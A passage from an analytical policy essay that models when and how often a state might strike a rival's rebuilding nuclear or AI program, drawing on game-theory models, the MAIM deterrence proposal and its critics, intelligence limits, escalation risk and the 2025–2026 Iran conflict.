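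This break-even point depends on how bad a crossing would be. If the attacker would lose only 40 from a crossing, the break-even point rises to 50 percent. In the case of AI, people dispute how bad a crossing would be. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by former White House official Jacob Stokes, argues that a country that built artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not automatically dominate its rivals, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. The newsletter *Import AI 430* describes a RAND study that found preventive attack most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to keep its lead. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could therefore set very different triggers.

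Even good analysts raise many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose an attacker reviews a program 100 times and the program is near the threshold in ten of those reviews. If the attacker's analysts raise the alarm in 80 percent of those ten reviews and in 10 percent of the other 90, they raise eight correct alarms and nine false ones.

| | Program is near | Program is not near |
| --- | --- | --- |
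| Analysts raise the alarm | 8 | 9 |
| Analysts see nothing alarming | 2 | 81 |

Only 8 of the 17 alarms are correct, so an alarm means a 47 percent chance that the program is near the threshold. That is above the break-even point of 20 percent, so the attacker should strike. But if the program is near the threshold in only two reviews out of 100, the same analysts raise 9.8 false alarms for every 1.6 correct ones. An alarm then means a 14 percent chance, and the attacker should wait. An assessor therefore has to consider how often the program is likely to be near the threshold, as well as how good the analysts are.

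The longer the policy continues, the more likely the attacker is to miss a recovery. If it has an 80 percent chance of noticing each recovery in time, it has a 67 percent chance of missing at least one of the first five and an 89 percent chance of missing at least one of the first ten. If it has a 95 percent chance of noticing each one, its chance of missing at least one in ten is still 40 percent. To keep that chance below 10 percent, it has to notice about 99 percent of recoveries in time. It can get closer to that rate by reacting to weaker signs, but it will then strike more often at programs that are not near the threshold.

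### How early the trigger has to be

There is always a delay between the first sign of recovery and the strike. Analysts have to agree on what they see, leaders have to decide and forces have to get ready, while the program keeps growing. If a program's effective compute grows G-fold a year and the attacker needs t years to respond, the attacker has to set the trigger at 1/G^t of the threshold. The table uses three of the growth rates from the estimates of recovery.

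| Yearly growth (G) | 3 months to respond | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 80% of threshold | 63% | 40% |
| 15 | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 40 | 40% | 16% | 2.5% |

If a program's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, an attacker that needs six months to carry out a strike must begin when the program has about a quarter of the compute the attacker fears. An attacker that needs a year must begin at 7 percent, when the program may have nothing dangerous to show. Allies and the attacker's own public would then find it hard to tell a well-timed strike from a false alarm.

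The speed of progress also affects whether an attacker would gain anything by striking. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers how China might respond to American progress toward superintelligence. If capabilities rise too fast, China may be caught by surprise, and if they rise too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. If the rise takes months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, unless a large algorithmic breakthrough caused a sudden jump. An attacker that needs a year to respond would have enough time only at the slower end of that range.

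### How doubt leads to mistaken wars

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid power shifts result from a state's decision to build weapons, which a rival can threaten war to prevent. The standard account of preventive war treats these shifts as simply happening. Debs and Monteiro argue that if the rival could see every such decision, there would be no preventive wars. A believable threat would deter the state from building any weapon that shifted power enough to be worth a war, and it could build lesser weapons without being attacked. War becomes possible when the rival may fail to see what the state is doing.

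In outline, their game runs as follows:

1. The target decides in secret whether to build a weapon.
2. If it builds, the attacker may find proof. If it doesn't, there is nothing to find.
3. The attacker decides whether to go to war, with or without proof.
4. If there is no war, the target completes any weapon it has started, and the balance of power shifts.

If the attacker never fought without proof, the target would have an incentive to build the weapon quickly and present it as an accomplished fact. But if the attacker always fought without proof, the target would gain nothing by building, so the attacker would have no reason to fight. Both sides therefore end up acting unpredictably, as in Gibilisco's game.

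Suppose again that war costs the attacker 20 and a finished weapon would cost it 100. The attacker finds proof half the time when there is a weapon program. Building costs the target 5, a finished weapon is worth 50 to it, and a war costs it 20. The attacker is undecided about fighting without proof when the chance of a hidden program is 20 percent. If m is the probability that the target builds, this means:

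0.5m / (1 − 0.5m) = 0.2, which gives m = 1/3

The target is undecided about building when its cost equals what it can expect to gain. If a is the probability that the attacker fights without proof:

5 = (1 − a) × (0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 20), which gives a = 2/3

The table shows how often each outcome occurs, and what happens if war becomes half as costly for the attacker.

| Outcome | War costs the attacker 20 | War costs the attacker 10 |
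| --- | --- | --- |
| Target builds, attacker finds proof and fights | 17% | 9% |
| Target builds, attacker fights without proof | 11% | 6% |
| Target builds and finishes the weapon | 6% | 3% |
| Target does not build, attacker fights anyway | 44% | 55% |
| Target does not build, attacker does not fight | 22% | 27% |

Lowering the cost of war deters more arming, but it also makes mistaken wars more common. Debs and Monteiro's most surprising result is that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to fight one against a country that isn't arming. In the example, 80 percent of the wars fought without proof are mistaken when the cost of war is 20, and 90 percent are mistaken when it is 10.

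Better intelligence has the opposite effect. If the attacker could find proof at least 64 percent of the time, the target would never build, and the attacker would know it had no reason to fight. In this example, raising the detection rate from 50 to 65 percent prevents every war, including the mistaken ones. An assessor should therefore be wary of a proposal that makes strikes cheaper without improving detection.

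### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was fought over a nuclear program that had ended. The United States had no conclusive evidence of a program and feared that it would find one too late. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in September 2002 that the government did not want the "smoking gun" to be a mushroom cloud. Officials also expected an easy war, and in November Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that it would last no longer than five months. The theory predicts mistaken wars when a government expects little harm from fighting and fears a large loss if a nuclear program succeeds.

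The game fits Iraq less well in its treatment of evidence. In the game, a target that isn't building produces nothing suspicious. Iraq, however, had bought aluminum tubes for rockets, which American intelligence mistook for centrifuge parts. The United States was therefore acting partly on misread evidence rather than on a calculated guess made without any.

The United States also had better information by the time it attacked Iraq. International inspectors returned there in November 2002, and in March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program. How much weight that finding deserves depends on how good the search was. If the chance of a program was one in three beforehand, finding nothing lowers it to 20 percent when the search would detect half of all programs, and to about 5 percent when it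 would detect 90 percent. A government gets no benefit from searching if it treats a lack of evidence as proof of good concealment.

This kind of suspicion already appears in discussions of AI. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests that a large military command complex in Beijing may serve partly or mainly to hide a data center for AGI. He says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, based on a review he calls preliminary and non-specialist, but adds that a covert program would try to conceal any evidence. That is true, so a government relying on public evidence could never rule out a hidden data center there. Before using such a site as a trigger for a strike, the attacker would have to say what observation would change its mind.

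### Striking when a program seems close

Debs and Monteiro's attacker wonders whether there is a program. An attacker that has struck once usually knows that there is, and wonders how far it has recovered. Bas and Coe's 2016 model fits this second situation better. Its main steps, which repeat until the rival has the bomb or the two states fight, are these:

1. The rival decides whether to keep working on the bomb, and luck affects how fast the work advances.
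2. The other state receives intelligence on the program, which may be wrong, and revises its estimate of how close the bomb is.
3. The state offers the rival terms or attacks.
4. If it does not attack and the rival continues, the program may succeed before the next review.

The attacker revises its earlier estimate instead of starting afresh, so the same report can justify waiting one year and striking the next. Suppose a strike has just set back a hypothetical program. Each year, the program has a 20 percent chance of moving from "far" to "close", and an annual intelligence report correctly identifies which it is 80 percent of the time. The attacker strikes once it believes the program is more likely than not to be close. This example ignores the chance that the program succeeds in the meantime.

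After one year, the chance that the program is close to success is 20 percent. An alarming first report raises it to 50 percent, which isn't quite enough to trigger a strike. By the second year, the passage of time alone raises it to 60 percent. If the second report is also alarming, the chance rises to 86 percent and the attacker strikes, with a one-in-seven chance of hitting a program that isn't yet close. If the second report is reassuring, the chance falls to 27 percent and the attacker waits despite that risk.

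Neither side has misread the evidence in either case. The time since the last strike also counts as evidence, so an attacker that received no reports would still grow more suspicious every year and would eventually strike, whether or not the target had rebuilt.

### Two proposals for AI

The best-known proposal for using force against AI programs is the March 2025 one that Wildeford and Delaney criticize. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence first, and that the threat of sabotage should therefore deter every government from trying. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data center.

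In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They single out one trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They recommend an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses that both sides understand in advance. They also recommend talks about where the red lines are and inspections to check whether any have been crossed.

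MAIM only partly provides for a rival that rebuilds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program, and they hope it will hold back superintelligence "for some years" until states can agree on something more stable. In their account, other states would respond to a persistent rival with more severe action rather than a regular series of strikes, and a rival that protected its project against sabotage would reveal its hostile intentions. They do not estimate how long a sabotaged project would take to recover or how often others would have to sabotage it.

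In a report CNAS published on August 27, 2026, Stokes considers what the United States might do if China were about to build AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report's discussion of sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Another option is preventive military strikes on Chinese data centers. Stokes asks the government to study and prepare for such strikes, although headlines made the report sound like a call for them. The French news article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* notes that Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

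Two of CNAS's nine recommendations concern the trigger: develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, and hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene. Stokes has also said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. This should come before choosing targets, because a government that chooses its targets first will be tempted to accept whatever evidence it has.

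None of the nine recommendations covers what to do if China rebuilds after a strike. The closest is the advice about stealing Chinese AGI, which assumes that prevention has failed. The organizers could cover rebuilding by continuing the exercise past the first strike and asking the players what they would do a year later.

CNAS also identifies a problem with its own trigger. It divides the approach to AGI into phases, from both countries pursuing it to both having it, but warns that the phases may blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither distinct nor observable. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, objected that strikes would be based on how China might or might not use its data centers. Better tracking would not fully answer this objection, because it would show what a data center can do but not what the Chinese government intends.

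### Could anyone see the line being crossed?

Jason Ross Arnold argued in an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers that MAIM has an observability problem, because chips and data centers are poor guides to a project's progress and a sudden gain in capability could surprise rivals. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could also lead a state to attack too early.

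Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence would have these problems and that MAIM's talks and inspections could reduce them. This is a fair defense of the inspections but a weaker defense of the threat to strike, because a government that has decided to attack at a certain line depends more on seeing that line than a government that has not. In Debs and Monteiro's model, given the same poor intelligence, an attacker that loses less by striking makes more mistaken attacks.

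David Abecassis, another critic, doubted that an intelligence recursion could serve as a red line even if others could see it, because it might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have this taking months to years, and that states could use an earlier red line if necessary. Even on that timeline, the response times in the table probably make an earlier line necessary, because an attacker that needs six months to respond cannot wait until a six-month recursion begins.

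They also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive is enough, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, so the uncertainty is about how the United States would respond. With AI, it may also be unclear whether anything has happened. A vague threat can deter an act that both sides would recognize, but it is much less useful against an act that one side can hide.

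Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether leaders would see a rival's AI project as an emergency, because the United States and China are only months apart and powerful states may lack the foresight to take drastic measures. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. Stokes's report supports Hendrycks and Khoja on foresight, since an analyst at a leading Washington research institute now wants the government to plan for such measures. But planning for them is a much smaller step than deciding to bomb a nuclear power.

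Wildeford and Delaney also found MAIM less reliable than nuclear deterrence, partly because the victim of sabotage might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because a project's developers will fear sabotage whoever carries it out. But they also expect early sabotage to signal to the rival that it has crossed a line. A developer whose training run fails for unknown reasons may blame a software error and start again. An attacker that wants its first strike to make clear what triggers a strike has to let the target know who struck and why.

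### Would the threat change the rival's mind?

Rehman and colleagues raised another objection, which applies even with perfect visibility. A country loses its project whether it halts the work or has it sabotaged, so it may prefer to keep trying. In the example of the secret weapon, this means setting the target's harm from war at zero instead of 20. The attacker then has to find proof 90 percent of the time to stop the target from building, up from 64 percent. Sabotage that does little harm beyond the project therefore needs much better intelligence to work as a deterrent.

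Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a rival it could not deter. The rival would have to spend resources protecting its project, which would slow the project, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid the worst sabotage. Both effects are plausible, but protection also hides the project, as it did in Iraq after 1981.

Rehman and colleagues also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this better describes the attempt to dominate other countries through superintelligence, and that disrupting that attempt is self-defense. Their argument requires knowing that the rival is making such an attempt, because sabotage prompted by a false alarm would be unilateral and coercive, as the critics say.

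Hendrycks and Khoja's larger hope is that the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections, which would provide a better trigger for strikes. Events in Iran since they wrote are discouraging, because normal inspections ended after the strikes and the June 2026 memorandum lasted only three weeks. Their plan has a better chance if states agree on inspections before anyone strikes, because a government that has just lost its data centers will not want to show an attacker where the new ones are.

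### Which signs of recovery would remain visible

At present, the largest AI projects are hard to hide. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers as costly to conceal, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the biggest ones give off too much heat to be easily put underground. An attacker could see a country rebuild such a site, but a program might also recover through better algorithms or with chips spread over many ordinary sites, which would be harder to see.

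| Sign of recovery | If progress comes from better algorithms | If the compute is spread out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction, heat and power use at large sites | Shows little | Largely disappears |
| Output and imports of AI chips | Shows little | Still shows the total, apart from smuggled and stockpiled chips |
| Tests of released models | Shows the result, with a delay | Shows the result, with a delay |
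| Published research | Shows some methods until researchers stop publishing | Unaffected |
| Spying on developers, or inspections | Can show progress directly | Can show progress, but there are more places to cover |

Chip supply is probably the best remaining sign if the compute is spread out, because a few factories make most advanced chips, no matter where buyers install them. Overlooking some chips also causes a fairly small error. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, an attacker that overlooks half of a program's chips underestimates its progress by about three months, and one that overlooks a third underestimates it by less than two months.

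Uncertainty about algorithmic progress causes larger errors. Suppose an attacker counts every chip correctly but knows only that algorithmic efficiency grows between threefold and 16-fold a year. A year after its last good information, its highest estimate of the program's effective compute is 5.3 times its lowest, a gap equal to about seven months of growth. After two years, the highest estimate is 28 times the lowest. If the trigger is set at 26 percent of the threshold, a program that has only just reached the trigger by the lowest estimate has already crossed the threshold by the highest. So an accurate chip count would not be enough to run that policy.

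The trigger could instead be the size of a training run, but this has the same weakness. An attacker waiting for runs of more than 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Existing chips can also change hands without any outward sign. In the earlier example of seizure, a developer whose share of the country's compute rises from 25 to 90 percent gains as much as from almost six months of growth at the 15-fold rate. The buildings would look the same from above and might use the same amount of power, because the chips would only have switched from serving customers to training a model.

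Tests of released models avoid most of these problems because they measure the combined effect of chips and methods. But they depend on the developer releasing its models, and even a cooperative developer may not release its strongest models for months. A government that expected a strike whenever its models reached a certain level would stop the releases, though the halt would be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. But Flerov could infer from the silence only that a secret project existed, not how close it was to success, which an attacker needs to know.

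That leaves spying and inspections as the only ways to observe an intelligence recursion or an unreleased model directly. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as lax, which suggests that spying would work well today. A company would surely tighten its security after a strike. The first strike could therefore have a good trigger, because the attacker would be watching large sites and poorly guarded developers. The trigger for a second strike would have to rely on chip counts and guesses about algorithms. A proposal that shows only how the attacker would know when to strike first omits the harder problem of knowing when to strike again.

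## Estimating the risk of retaliation and escalation

Each time the trigger leads to a strike, the target may retaliate, and the fighting may grow into a wider war. Suppose every strike has the same chance, q, of causing a major escalation, and what happens after one strike has no effect on the next. The chance that a single strike passes without escalation is 1 − q, so the chance that n strikes cause at least one escalation is:

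1 − (1 − q)^n

| Risk per strike (q) | 5 strikes | 10 strikes | 20 strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

A government might accept a 5 percent risk once, but the cumulative risk passes 50 percent with the 14th such strike. To keep the cumulative risk below 10 percent over ten strikes, it would need a risk of about 1 percent per strike.

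The less each strike delays a program, the more often the attacker has to strike, and the higher the total risk of escalation. If each strike has a 5 percent chance of causing escalation, the risk over ten years is 23 percent when each strike delays the program by two years and 64 percent when each delays it by six months. If destroying 90 percent of an AI program's compute delays it by ten months each time, the attacker needs 12 strikes over the same period, and the risk is 46 percent.

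An assessor also has to define "major escalation" before estimating q. Some retaliation is almost certain after a large attack on a country like Iran, while a war that draws in its neighbors is less likely.

### Why the rounds affect one another

The risk from each strike depends on the strikes before it. The risk may fall if the two sides learn what the other will tolerate or set up ways of warning each other, but it may rise if the target decides that restraint doesn't protect it or learns which of the attacker's allies are easiest to hurt. The table starts with a 5 percent risk and shows how much it matters whether the risk then rises or falls.

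| Risk from one strike to the next | Total after 5 strikes | Total after 10 strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls by a fifth | 16% | 20% |
| Stays the same | 23% | 40% |
| Rises by a fifth | 32% | 76% |

If the risk keeps falling by a fifth with each strike, the cumulative risk stays below about 22 percent, however many strikes follow. An assessor should therefore put as much effort into estimating the trend as into estimating the risk of the first strike.

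Several strikes without escalation lower the estimated risk of the next one less than an attacker might expect. Suppose the attacker doesn't know whether its rival is cautious, with a 1 percent risk of escalation per strike, or volatile, with a 9 percent risk, and thinks both are equally likely. The estimated risk of the first strike is then 5 percent. After ten strikes without escalation, there is still a 30 percent chance that the rival is volatile, and the estimated risk of the next strike has fallen only to 3.4 percent.

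Gaza gives a rough idea of how a small risk accumulates. Israel launched about one major operation there for every 390 routine episodes that Berman and colleagues counted. That is a risk of about a quarter of one percent per episode, but it was enough for three wars in a decade. The figure is only a guide, because some of the operations were deliberate decisions that did not grow out of the latest exchange.

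### How Iran's retaliation changed

Israel's single strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 brought no military response at the time. Iraq was fighting Iran, and Syria denied that it had lost a reactor.

In June 2025 Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel throughout the 12-day campaign, but its retaliation against the United States was close to symbolic. It gave warning before firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, and the attack killed nobody. Iran left the Strait of Hormuz open. Hezbollah, which had lost much of its leadership in a war with Israel the year before, stayed out of the fighting.

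Iran held back much less in 2026. It attacked American allies in the region as well as Israel, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The war also spread to Lebanon. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and about a month later another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. *Data Center Warfare* reports that Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets, including Microsoft, Meta and Google. It describes the attacks as punishment for important American companies and the local organizations that stored data with them, and as a threat of more attacks if Iran's demands were not met.

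Greater military strength does not explain the difference. Iran already had missiles, drones and a coast on the strait in 2025. Two other things had changed:

- **The attackers' aims:** in 2026 they killed Iran's supreme leader, and the United States said it wanted to bring down the government. Leaders who expect to be overthrown have little reason to save their strongest measures for later.
- **Iran's experience:** it had been restrained toward the United States in 2025, and the United States bombed it again eight months later, in the middle of negotiations.

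Both changes came at once, so we can't tell from the February war which mattered more. The June exchange suggests that experience did, because Iran attacked Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan in reply to American strikes far smaller than those of February. If Iran had been responding only to the size of the attack, it might have gone back to giving a warning and firing a few missiles. But the war had not formally ended, and Iran's leaders may still have thought they were fighting for survival. The exchanges in November were small again, so the risk has not risen with every round.

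Before 2026, an assessor could easily have underestimated the chance that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had threatened for decades to close it but had never done so, even when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. A government's past restraint is weak evidence of what it will do once it has more to lose.

Closing the strait also gave Iran something to bargain with. Qatar's proposal of November 2026 lists reopening it among Iran's concessions, alongside access for inspectors. A strike can therefore reduce one danger but leave the target with new leverage, which the attacker must then make concessions to remove.

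### Whether strikes make a target want a bomb

If repeated attacks make Iran's leaders want a bomb more, as Yacoubian expects, even a fairly small change could offset the benefit of the delay that strikes cause. Suppose that, without strikes, there is a 5 percent chance each year that the leaders decide to build a bomb, and that building it takes six months. The chance that they have a bomb within five years is then about 21 percent. If strikes lengthen the work to a year but raise the yearly chance of a decision to 15 percent, the chance of a bomb within five years rises to 48 percent. With the yearly chance still at 15 percent, strikes would have to lengthen the work to more than three and a half years to bring the five-year chance back to 21 percent.

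This leaves out the possibility that the attacker notices the work and strikes again, which is the point of the policy. With these numbers, the attacker would have to catch and stop 57 percent of the attempts to be no worse off than if it had never struck.

Iraq's secret program after 1981 is the best evidence that an attack can make a government want a bomb more, and Iran's higher enrichment after the sabotage of 2021 is further evidence. The 2026 campaign killed Ali Khamenei, who had said publicly for years that Islam forbids nuclear weapons, and his successor may disagree. Leaders who feel threatened can also compare Libya with North Korea. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government in 2011. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and no state has attacked it since. However, North Korea could devastate Seoul with artillery before it had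 a bomb, so the bomb added less to its security than the comparison suggests.

Syria, however, did not rebuild its reactor, and Iraq gave up its program after 1991. These cases show that leaders may want a bomb more than before and still not try to build one, because trying has become more dangerous or too difficult. Iran may also feel less need for a bomb now that it can retaliate powerfully by closing the strait, although doing so has not stopped the American strikes.

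There is better evidence that strikes strengthen the desire for a bomb than that they lead to more attempts to build one. A policy that relies on the target's fear of being caught needs good intelligence to sustain that fear, and in Iran the strikes have made the intelligence worse.

### A rival that already has nuclear weapons

None of the states whose nuclear programs have been discussed so far could retaliate with a nuclear weapon. China could retaliate that way if its AI projects were attacked, and so could the United States if China attacked American ones.

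The fullest study of whether AI could lead to such attacks is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who wrote it for the research organization RAND. According to *Import AI 430*, they base their analysis on four variables:

- **The power shift:** how large, fast and lasting leaders expect it to be.
- **Effectiveness:** how well the various ways of preventing it would work.
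- **Costs:** what each of those ways would cost the attacker.
- **Inevitability:** whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The abstract of a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which can include attacks short of war.

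One plausible reason for the difference is that a state with AGI knows how valuable it is, while a state that fears a rival's AGI is still guessing. The result matters for a policy of repeated strikes because preserving a monopoly on AGI requires one. The first country to build AGI would have to hold back every other country that could build it, for as long as it wanted to keep the monopoly.

The low probability is easy to misuse because it is the chance that states start a war over AGI, whereas q is the chance that a strike escalates once launched. If leaders hold back because they think a strike on a nuclear power would be disastrous, attacks will be rare even though q is high.

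Leaders who expect AGI to bring a decisive advantage are the most tempted to attack, and the study suggests that they would be more willing to take the risk if they thought they could avoid a general war. Jack Clark, who writes *Import AI*, further concludes that the temptation will be weaker if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because countries that are behind will feel they have time to catch up.

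A first strike would change some of these variables for the next decision. Both governments would have more reason to believe that conflict was inevitable, which would strengthen the attacker's case for striking again and give the target a reason to strike first. The target would probably also disperse and harden its data centers, as Burdette and Demelash recommend doing in advance. That would make further limited strikes less effective and might lead the attacker to use heavier ones.

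James Fearon, whose theory of the commitment problem underlies much of the case for preventive war, doubts that AGI would give its owner the power a preventive attacker fears. He makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He expects that even a country with AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a perfect defense against them. The rival could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably or keep critical systems off computer networks. If a nuclear state were coerced on a matter it cared about enough, it could also respond by raising the risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons.

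If Fearon is right, a state has less reason to strike a nuclear-armed rival's AI program, because it could survive the rival's success and because the rival can respond to strikes with nuclear threats. Another contributor, Karl Mueller of RAND, points out that leaders will act on what they believe, so a government may still attack if it wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons.

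Even a small risk of nuclear use adds up over a series of strikes. Suppose each open strike on a nuclear power has a 5 percent chance of causing a major escalation, and one major escalation in 20 involves the use of nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear use is then 0.25 percent per strike and about 3 percent over 12 strikes. In the simulation of AI strikes, the campaign that caused the longest delays struck monthly, which would bring the risk to about 6 percent in two years. Nobody can estimate these inputs with much confidence, but leaving them out of an assessment treats the risk as zero.

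Time pressure could make the estimates worse. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about the emergence of AGI. The response participants wanted from the US government depended on how much time they thought it had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Officials would normally use those same procedures to consider what the other side might do next. Stokes, in the CNAS report on planning for Chinese AGI, wants the agencies that would choose the targets to also consider the risk of a general war.

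### Covert sabotage, open strikes and strikes on third countries

Mueller's chapter separates attacks by how destructive and outrageous they are and by how easily the target can tell who was responsible. Both affect how an attack might escalate.

Covert sabotage gives the target a way to avoid retaliating, because it may not know who was responsible or may prefer not to say. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Natanz, which supports Stokes's view, quoted by Wilkins, that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco, and many analysts regarded these as retaliation for Stuxnet.

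But a long series of covert attacks is hard to keep secret. If each has a 20 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of five is exposed is 67 percent, and the target may then reexamine its earlier accidents. Doubt about who was responsible can also spread the conflict. A developer whose training runs keep failing might blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary software error for an attack. Mueller adds that some attacks on AI projects would be very cheap, so defenses may not deter them even if most attempts fail. Sabotage could therefore involve many more attacks than bombing, and the total risk could be high even if the risk per attack is low.

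**Open strikes** leave no doubt about who attacked and put public pressure on the target's government to respond. The most obvious response to an attack on data centers is to strike the attacker's data centers. Suppose the attacker destroys 90 percent of its rival's compute and loses half of its own in return. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rival falls back ten months and the attacker three, so the attacker's lead grows by seven months instead of ten. If the rival can also destroy 90 percent of the attacker's compute, the lead does not grow.

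The target might also attack first. Mueller notes that a state can protect its AI projects by preventively destroying an adversary's ability to strike them. A government that has been bombed twice and expects a third round has a strong reason to consider attacking the aircraft and missiles that would be used against it.

**Strikes on third countries** draw in governments that had no part in the original dispute. Such strikes may be less provocative to the country whose program they are meant to slow than strikes on its own territory. But the country that is hit may retaliate, and its allies may have promised to defend it. Taiwan's factories make most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use, so a Chinese attempt to cut off the American supply could become a war over Taiwan.

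Retaliation can spread to countries other than the attacker. Iran has often struck the Gulf states, which are closer and easier to hit than the United States. Host countries learn that foreign bases and data centers make them targets, and they may stop cooperating with the attacker. An assessor should estimate the risk for each country the target could hit, including those that would have no say in the decision to strike.

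### Whether limited attacks stay limited

Supporters of limited strikes can argue that leaders rarely enter large wars by accident, and Mueller considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not start that way. If he is right, a limited attack becomes a general war only when one side decides that a general war is better than absorbing the attack, which would seldom be a sensible decision against a nuclear power. Routine exchanges in Gaza also tended to die down, but Berman and colleagues left the three major operations out of their measurement.

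Ukraine's refinery campaign has been a much harder test, because Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in reply, which is probably the best evidence that a nuclear power will tolerate repeated attacks on an important industry. However, Russia was already fighting a full-scale war against Ukraine, so the strikes could not start one. A country at peace with its attacker would have many more ways to escalate without using nuclear weapons.

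India and Pakistan are a closer match, because both have nuclear weapons and India attacked in separate rounds, in response to attacks by militants whom it accused Pakistan of supporting. In 2016 Indian troops raided camps just across the line that divides Kashmir. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a site deeper inside Pakistan. In May 2025 India fired missiles at nine sites, and within days each country was attacking the other's air bases. All three crises ended quickly, the last after four days, which supports the view that nuclear rivals can stop escalating. But each Indian attack was larger than the one before, and Pakistan's response to the latest was its heaviest. If strikes on AI programs followed the same pattern, estimates based on the early rounds would understate the risk of later ones.

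The rival may also answer every attack with one of its own, which doubles the number of attacks that could escalate. If each attack has a 5 percent chance of escalating, the risk of escalation over ten rounds is then 64 percent instead of 40 percent.

Shared dangers may give rivals a reason to avoid escalation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race toward AGI as a series of games and suggests that cumulative risks, such as the misuse or proliferation of AI, could create conditions for cooperation. Others at RAND seek to promote stability by making attacks less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as nuclear forces able to survive a first strike helped stabilize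 the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's initiative on AGI, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances in place of threats of preventive war.

Resilience is less useful to a government that wants to stop its rival from building superintelligence at all. If both countries can recover from an attack, each has less reason to strike first, but neither can delay the other for long with limited strikes. A government that still wanted prevention would need larger or more frequent attacks, and both would raise the risk of war.

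## Counting the costs, and deciding how the policy would end

Even if no strike escalates, a government spends money, uses up weapons, and loses lives and political support with each one. The best figures come from the 2026 Iran war, although it was much larger than a repeated-strike policy requires.

### What the Iran war has cost

By November 13, 2026, the war had cost the United States an estimated $48.3 billion, according to ABC News' *Iran war costs surpass $48B as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026). The figure covers military operations and the replacement of equipment and munitions, but not damage to American bases, which an AP analysis estimated at billions of dollars.

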